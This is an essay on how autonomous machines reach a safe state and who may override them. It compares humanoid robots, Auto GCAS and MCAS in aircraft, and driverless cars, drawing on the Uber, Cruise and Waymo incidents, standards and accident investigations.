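A kick in the shin from such a step would probably harm a person less than the robot's fall would, at least if the person is a healthy adult. A leg with an effective mass of 5 kg that swings at 2 m/s carries 10 joules, a hundredth of what the falling body would release. This comparison doesn't cover a foot that comes down on somebody with the robot's full weight. Letting the robot step, away from people where it can, and having it sit before anyone is near enough to be hit would be a better rule than forbidding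 such steps whenever a person is close. Sitting works only while the robot is still balanced, so this again favours kneeling early.

Another option is to use wheels instead of legs. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works. This seems to me the stronger design for flat factory floors, unless the job involves steps or very narrow spaces.

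### Who may overrule it

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics, whose safety pendant lets a human manager halt a humanoid at once. FORT's systems can also give the robot information from beyond its own sensors, which might help at blind corners.

The manager monitors the robot and can intervene, but reacts too slowly to prevent most collisions. The pendant is therefore more useful for trouble that the robot's sensors don't recognise, such as a stack of boxes that is starting to lean.

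Everyone near a robot should be able to stop it, since a needless stop delays work by only a minute or two. Starting it needlessly could injure somebody, so only a trained person who can see that nobody is under the robot or within its reach should be able to start it. IDEC lists a clause in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control". A single point of control is meant to prevent anyone at another console from setting a robot moving while a technician is working on it.

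Overrides should also be more limited here than in bomb disposal, where often only the robot is at risk. A warehouse manager in a hurry should not be able to cancel the kneeling response while people are nearby, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

A stop button is hardest to make safe when the robot has already pinned someone. A controlled descent could press the robot further onto the person, and a power cut could drop its whole weight on them. A pendant might offer a second command that makes the robot hold its posture or back away, but whoever uses it must then judge the situation under stress.

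Whoever holds the pendant should also stand well back. In September 2026, a humanoid in China kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand during a test, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The report is only a few sentences long and attributes the kick to an apparent malfunction, so it isn't evidence that the robot resisted control. But the engineer did lose the remote, and a robot that sits down when it loses the signal would then be safer than one that waits for the next command.

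### A standard still in draft

No published international standard covers these machines yet. The British standards body BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories.

ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap. ISO defines its scope as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels as well as humanoids. Because the definition is based on stability, it doesn't depend on what counts as a humanoid. The experts had trouble agreeing on that, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told a conference, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드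 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and Franklin expects it to be published around May 2028. It is now a committee draft, which the committee reviews before a wider vote. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so its first customers will probably have to judge the robot's safety without the finished standard.

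Agility is also helping to write the standard, as is Novanta, another company in the working group. Both companies know the machines well, but they have an interest in rules that their products can meet. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the method. One maker could then have its robot sit down while another relied on recovery steps. Testing will be the difficult part, because a robot that stays up after ten pushes from the front may fall at the first push from the side.

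The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It would not apply to a humanoid in a home or to one performing for visitors at an exhibition like the one in Beijing.

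## Aircraft that take control from the pilot

An aircraft in flight can't sit down when something goes wrong, as a walking robot can, so to protect itself it has to steer out of danger, sometimes against what the pilot is doing. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this in F-16 and F-35 fighter jets, pulling them up just before they would hit the ground. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to improve the handling of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, but it also acted against the pilots, pushing the nose down at the wrong time on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

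### Why warnings were not enough

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond to it. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the g-forces of a tight turn. These accidents cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

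The US Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions by warning pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning must come early enough for the pilot to react and then pull up. It therefore often went off when the pilot had everything under control, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed it because they were overloaded or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent these collisions either, and experienced pilots had them as often as inexperienced ones.

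A rough calculation shows why the warnings were so annoying. Suppose a jet dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, $t$ seconds pass before it starts to pull up, and it then pulls $n$ times the force of gravity. It loses a height of about

$$h = vt\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{g(n-1)}$$

In a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s, an automatic 5 g recovery that takes one second to roll the wings level needs about 640 m of height. If a pilot first takes five seconds to react to a warning, the recovery needs about 1,530 m. A warning that allows for this delay therefore sounds before a pilot who plans to pull out at 1,200 m has started to do so, even though the pilot would still have three seconds to spare at that height.

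The automatic system can wait because it reacts almost at once and pulls hard. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on bringing the technology to light aircraft, note that certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. At 2 g, the jet in the example would need about 2,040 m, so the automatic system would have to interrupt the pilot even earlier than the warning did. Giving a system more authority can therefore reduce how often it takes over.

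### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

The version that engineers built in the 1980s used a radar that measured the height of the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Since 1992, Auto GCAS has used a digital terrain map instead. As Griffin and colleagues describe it, the system works in four steps:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on the map and scans the terrain ahead, usually in a fan shape that bends into a turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which leaves a simple profile of height against distance.
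2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and it keeps updating this prediction.
3. It lays the predicted path over the terrain profile. If the two touch anywhere, it requests a recovery.
4. The flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up at 5 g, cancelling the pilot's inputs if necessary. The pilot gets control back when the danger has passed.

In the second step, the computer predicts the escape rather than the crash, so it can leave the pilot alone for as long as an escape remains possible. This matters because many dives, including most of those that pilots fly on purpose, would end in a crash if nobody acted.

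The engineers still had to decide how small the margin could get. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended. These tests gave a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment a recovery would succeed. Earlier attempts had measured height above the ground, but time proved more useful, and a single equation could approximate the pilots' limit for all aircraft.

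Auto GCAS acts only after a competent human would have acted. Automatic emergency braking in cars does much the same.

Air Force test crews measure the risk of a dive by how much time it leaves them to react. According to LeClair and colleagues, the crews treat more than 8 seconds as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system that they trust. These limits come from practice, and nobody has validated them statistically. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) outlines flight tests in which crews were to begin with at least 4 seconds and work down through 3 and 2 to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

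Airman magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 and was less than four seconds from impact. His instructor could see the dive but knew the student would not wake in time to pull out. The jet rolled upright by itself, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

### Three rules in order

Auto GCAS has three design rules. It must not cause an accident, it must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. When they conflict, the earlier rule takes priority. Asimov's laws are ranked in the same way, but the first rule of Auto GCAS covers only harm that the system causes, not harm that it fails to prevent.

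The system therefore does nothing when its data is in doubt. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of sensors that report which way up the aircraft is. If the software can't verify their readings, it disables itself, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground. A pilot who was unconscious at that moment would die, but acting on bad data could kill a pilot who was in no danger.

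Auto GCAS is designed to put the mission above the pilot's life because pilots can switch it off, and would probably do so much of the time if it kept spoiling their attacks. The same reasoning explains why it goes into standby when the landing gear is down. Griffin and colleagues report that a recovery system for landings would have risked too many unnecessary pull-ups.

Unwanted pull-ups still happen. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a member of a US test squadron who counted three in 1,000 flying hours. At 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use for an F-16, that is about one per aircraft per year. That rate is about three times the goal LeClair and colleagues propose for light aircraft cruising over mountains, though it comes from one pilot's recollection of one squadron. Another pilot told the site that unwanted pull-ups were easy to "paddle off", or cancel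 with a switch on the control stick.

The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, counted nine F-16s and ten pilots saved after six years in service. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, but that figure is based on a comparison with past accidents, not on its record in service. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and its programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

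Pilots might take more risks because they expect the system to save them. The system's display shows two arrows that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said the arrows helped them anticipate the system's actions, but pilots could also use the arrows to see how close to the ground they can fly. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not report that anyone has done it.

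### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings were redesigned. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

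In the original design, MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the tail with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

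Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both from the preliminary accident reports. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives this sequence for the Ethiopian flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
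| Shortly after take-off | The left sensor reads 74.5°, which is 59.2° more than the right one. The captain's control column starts to shake as a stall warning. |
| After the flaps retract | MCAS trims the nose down for 9 s. |
| 3 s later | The captain trims the nose up but only partly undoes the movement. |
| 5 s after the captain stops | MCAS trims the nose down again. The captain fully counters this movement, but part of the first one remains. |
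| Shortly afterwards | The crew discuss the cutout switches, which disconnect the tail's electric motor, and apparently use them. |
| 32 s before impact | Two brief nose-up inputs suggest that the switches are on again. |
| About 27 s before impact | MCAS trims the nose down once more, and the aircraft starts to pitch down. |

The cutout switches completely overrode MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. They may have turned the trim motor back on to regain electric trim.

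On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but only partly reversed the last few. In effect, they vetoed the system about 20 times, for five seconds each time.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew also countered MCAS several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. The override could therefore save the aircraft if the pilots realized in time that they needed it.

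### The pilot Boeing assumed

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement easily and correct it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column.

On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to trim 12 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail. This delay doesn't show that the captain was unusually slow. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. Test pilots therefore noticed a turning trim wheel, a heavier column and a dropping nose. The pilots on the real flights also had a shaking column and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

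The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. None of the three crews, including the one that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed. The time-budget test is hard to apply to MCAS because one broken sensor both created the danger and set off the alerts that made the danger harder to recognise.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing and other manufacturers account for every alert that might accompany a failure. It also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had pointed out that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

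Pilots also knew too little about MCAS. Boeing left out specific MCAS training because it assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction as a familiar trim fault, according to *Flying*. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The directive was not enough to prevent the Ethiopian crash four months later.

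Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, changed the software more than the pilots' instructions. MCAS now compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots also receive training on MCAS.

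### Feature by feature

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The last escape path is about to touch the terrain | One sensor reads above a threshold |
| Sensor checks | Monitors the data and stands by if it is doubtful | Doesn't compare the two sensors |
| Authority | Rolls upright and pulls 5 g, cancelling the pilot's inputs if needed | Moves the tail nose-down for up to about 10 s at a time |
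| Repetition | Only if a new prediction touches the terrain | Five seconds after each correction, while the reading stays high |
| Override | A switch on the stick, or the pilot turns the system off | Trim switches for five seconds, or cutout switches that also remove electric trim |
| Disclosure | Arrows show that a recovery is near | No specific training before the first crash |
| Testing | Thousands of automatic recoveries in flight | Simulator tests of a false activation without its other alerts |

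The 2010 test project alone included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

A late trigger alone would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because a false reading of 74.5 degrees is far above any threshold Boeing could sensibly have chosen. The rule to do no harm would have helped much more. The two sensors differed by about 20 degrees throughout the Lion Air flight and by 59 on the Ethiopian one. If the system had stayed inactive when its data was doubtful, the pilots would have had a noisy cockpit but an aircraft they could probably fly.

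The systems also differ in what happens when they activate by mistake. Auto GCAS usually makes the aircraft climb, which spoils an attack run or disturbs a formation but leaves the pilot time to respond. MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground shortly after take-off. LeClair and colleagues make a similar distinction for light aircraft, calling an activation a nuisance only if the pilot doesn't have to intervene to stay safe.

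### Autonomy or its limits

One lesson to draw from MCAS is that software should not take control from a pilot at all. Boeing believed it had kept the system within safe limits. Pilots could interrupt it at any time, and the company had tested a false activation with pilots in a simulator. Its mistake was an assumption about people that the regulator's guidance allowed. Designers of the next system may make another assumption that looks just as reasonable, and testing may not reveal it. Even LeClair and colleagues, who want Auto GCAS in light aircraft, think flight and simulator tests alone are unlikely to show how often a complex system fails, and call for large numbers of randomised simulations as well. It also supports this lesson that the crew who survived the fault did so by taking all control away from the software.

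A general objection to autonomy is hard to reconcile with Auto GCAS, which takes more control than MCAS did and requires less consent. Auto GCAS can cancel the pilot's inputs and is most valuable when the pilot is unconscious and out of the loop. MCAS always had two pilots on the loop, and Boeing's case for its safety depended on them. Requiring human supervision would not have prevented the crashes, because the original design already relied on it too heavily. Boeing's redesign still let MCAS act without permission but changed the conditions under which it could do so.

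LeClair and colleagues take this second view. They conclude from the 737 MAX that it isn't enough to show that Auto GCAS prevents collisions, because its designers must also minimise the collisions it could cause. They use a measure from systems that keep airliners from hitting each other:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collisions with the system}}{\text{collisions without it}}$$

The numerator counts collisions that the system can't prevent, tries but fails to prevent, or causes. Suppose that a fighter fleet would have 20 ground collisions without the system. If one still happens because the system can't act with the landing gear down, one happens despite an attempted recovery and the system causes one, the ratio is 3/20, or 0.15. A handling aid such as MCAS has far fewer crashes to prevent. If it prevented one over the same period and caused two, its ratio would be 2. A system that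 addresses a rare danger therefore has to be much less likely to cause harm than one that addresses a common danger.

The ratio gives all deaths equal weight, although many people would find it worse for a system to kill a pilot who was flying safely than to fail to save one who was about to crash. LeClair and colleagues agree that the first kind of failure should be rarer. They propose a limit of one dangerous false activation per 100,000 hours for light aircraft in cruise. At that rate, an airline with 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have 12 dangerous false activations a year, so a limit that makes sense for a private plane may be far too loose for an airliner.

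The two records are also hard to compare. The official count for Auto GCAS covers the pilots it saved and would not include an accident it caused, and fighters fly in very different conditions from airliners. Still, the two systems differ mostly in the limits on their authority, and the redesign of MCAS tightened several of those limits. This makes the second reading more convincing, as long as designers count the pilot's reaction among the things that can fail. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to transfer control smoothly, and the two systems differ especially clearly in this respect. After a recovery, Auto GCAS hands over an aircraft that is upright and climbing, whereas the Ethiopian crew got back an aircraft that they had to pull hard on the column to keep level.

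## Driverless cars and their human supervisors

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop and wait for help. The safe state of a driverless car, which engineers call its minimal risk condition, is a stable stop that makes a crash less likely when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car may stop in its lane or pull over to the roadside. A person then often has to help it continue, either from the driver's seat or remotely, and a remote helper may be on another continent.

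### Emergency braking left to the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

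| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the console, where she has put her phone. |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane. |
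| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that would stay out of the way. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

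Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the software did not alert them. If the software could still avoid the crash within its limits after the delay, it braked. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

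Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, because Uber's test cars had already had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking, but more needless braking would probably have increased the risk of rear-end crashes.

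The time-budget test shows that the operator could do little once the software recognised the emergency. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 29 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 s without braking. The car therefore had to start braking about 1.4 s before impact to stop in time, or slightly earlier because brakes take time to reach full force.

| First sign of danger | Time before impact | Time budget |
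|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the woman | 5.6 s | 4.2 s |
| She becomes visible on the car's video | About 2 s | 0.6 s |
| The software predicts a collision | 1.2 s | None |
| The alert sounds | 0.2 s | None |

The software had more than enough time to respond but lost it to changing classifications. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much farther than the video suggests, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. An operator who relied on the alert could not have done either.

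Unlike Auto GCAS, which also acts late but then pulls up hard, Uber's software waited and then used only a fraction of the car's braking power. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the software predicted the collision. By the police's estimate of the brakes and road surface, the car could have stopped in 21 m if full braking had begun at once. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph.

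The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber said that every system required by federal safety standards stayed on, so those standards evidently did not require automatic braking at the time.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. Still, a simple reflex to brake for anything in front of the car would have been a useful check on the software's attempts to identify the object.

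The operator had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which fits the research on vigilance. Uber had made the problem worse by removing the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's braking system available while its own software was driving. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash.

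### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi could not have predicted the accident and slowed only slightly before it hit her.

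Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over while the woman was pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, which was avoidable. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent blamed three errors: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's location.

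Pulling over would have been the right response to a side impact, because it gets the car out of traffic, but no side impact had happened. Stopping and pulling over can both count as reaching a minimal risk condition, but pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is around and beneath it.

Suppose that staying in the lane after a crash carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that another vehicle will cause a serious injury, and that pulling over with someone under the car is almost certain to cause one. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. It can't be that sure if it has just hit something and can no longer locate a pedestrian it was tracking a moment earlier.

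A remote supervisor would have had very little time to stop the taxi once it was moving. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about four seconds. In that time the supervisor would have had to connect to the car, work out from its cameras that a person was trapped, and send a command. The supervisor would have had much more time while the taxi stood still. A rule could require human approval before a car moves after a possible collision with a person. The supervisor would then make the decision while the car was stopped, when waiting does the least harm. The rule would also keep the patient where the car stopped, which paramedics would prefer.

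The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving safety, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

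### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi can request remote assistance over a data link when its software can't resolve a problem. Waymo, the largest American operator and a sister company of Google, described its system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and an available agent answers a question or suggests a path. The software stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion. The agents don't watch the cars as they drive.

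An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most questions before the answer arrives. Waymo doesn't rely on agents to prevent collisions. The most direct control they have is a tool that can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, and by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them take direct control of a stationary car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph.

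Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for the company's 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though the true ratio depends on how many cars are on the road, and Waymo keeps its own figure confidential. At that staffing level, agents work about 11,800 hours a week for 400,000 trips, or less than two minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. On an ordinary day the cars must therefore handle nearly everything without help.

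Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares seven companies. Five of them gave figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |

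Markey's office worries that a slow link could make advice out of date. This matters a great deal if staff drive the car directly, since a car at 30 mph travels more than 3 m in a quarter of a second. Delay matters much less when the car has stopped at a junction to request advice, because a person already needs seconds to look at the picture and answer, and longer if every agent is busy.

Waymo says its cars can keep driving if the link fails completely, until they find a suitable place to pull over. They are also designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. Whether pulling over is safe then depends on the car's own assessment of what it has hit, as it did in the Cruise accident.

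The companies all told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Software can reject a path through a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because it can't determine whether a rule applies, it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

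Every company also refused to disclose how often its staff help the cars. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the important question is whether the car and the remote assistant together are safe enough. This seems right, and it makes the missing figures a serious gap. If a company reduced its staff, or if its cars needed help more often, outsiders might not find out until the cars stopped.

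### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the requests created a backlog.

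Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal. Cars waited at junctions for answers, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stoppage. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

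Even so, a car that stops for several minutes can do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, probably mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

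The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that it probably missed many, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car themselves, while the city counted at least four.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called this an "operational management failure", since the cars' software did not appear to have failed. The cars waited for approval, as Waymo had designed them to. In Baum and Laux's terms, the gate stayed shut because nobody answered. Waymo had put a human in the loop for a decision that its cars could usually make correctly, and too many cars needed approval at once.

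### Why a good ratio fails suddenly

A staffing level that works on normal days can become inadequate within minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 20 agents, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and on a normal day each car drives for 30 minutes between requests. The fleet then sends about 26 requests a minute. The agents can handle 40, so the average wait is less than a second.

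In a power cut, the cars reach traffic lights that are out and drive for only 10 minutes between requests. The fleet sends about 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can handle. After 10 minutes, around 240 cars are waiting for an agent.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $c$ the number of agents, $s$ the time each request takes, $Z$ the driving time between requests and $W$ the average wait. When the agents are always busy, they need $Ns/c$ to get round the whole fleet, so the queue settles where

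$$Z + W + s = \frac{Ns}{c}$$

Here $Ns/c$ is 20 minutes, so the wait is 20 − 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 minutes. About 380 cars, nearly half the fleet, are waiting at any moment.

| Driving time between requests | Agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 20 | Less than 1 s |
| 20 min | 20 | Less than 1 min |
| 15 min | 20 | 4.5 min |
| 10 min | 20 | 9.5 min |
| 10 min | 40 | Less than 1 min |

The wait hardly changes while the agents have spare time, then rises steeply when they are almost fully busy. A company that watches only the average wait would get little warning, so it would do better to watch how busy the agents are or how fast requests are increasing.

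Real traffic would make the queue worse, because waiting cars block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stuck Waymos were blocking other Waymos. Staff might therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Doubling the number of agents would solve the problem in this example, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company that operates in several cities can share its agents between them, which works unless the cities have emergencies at the same time. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. The original 20 agents would be enough if each car could cross enough dark lights without confirmation to drive for 20 minutes between requests.

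Waymo chose this approach and can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking a blackout gives the cars more local autonomy when human help is scarce, but it also removes a check when junctions are most chaotic, so its value depends on how well the cars can cross them unaided. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo hasn't disclosed how many of them an agent had approved.

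### Supervisors in the street

Driverless cars also have to respond to people who don't work for the company that operates them. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car, the firefighters may have to move it themselves. Murphy and Woods's second law, on responding to people according to their roles, applies to firefighters too.

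Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused its freeway service across the country, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*.

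Waymo later recalled its cars, through a software update, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down because a police car was swerving in front of him with its lights on. The Waymo was apparently not uncertain enough to stop and request help. Remote assistance can't correct this kind of mistake because the agents don't monitor the cars and learn of a problem only when a car sends a request.

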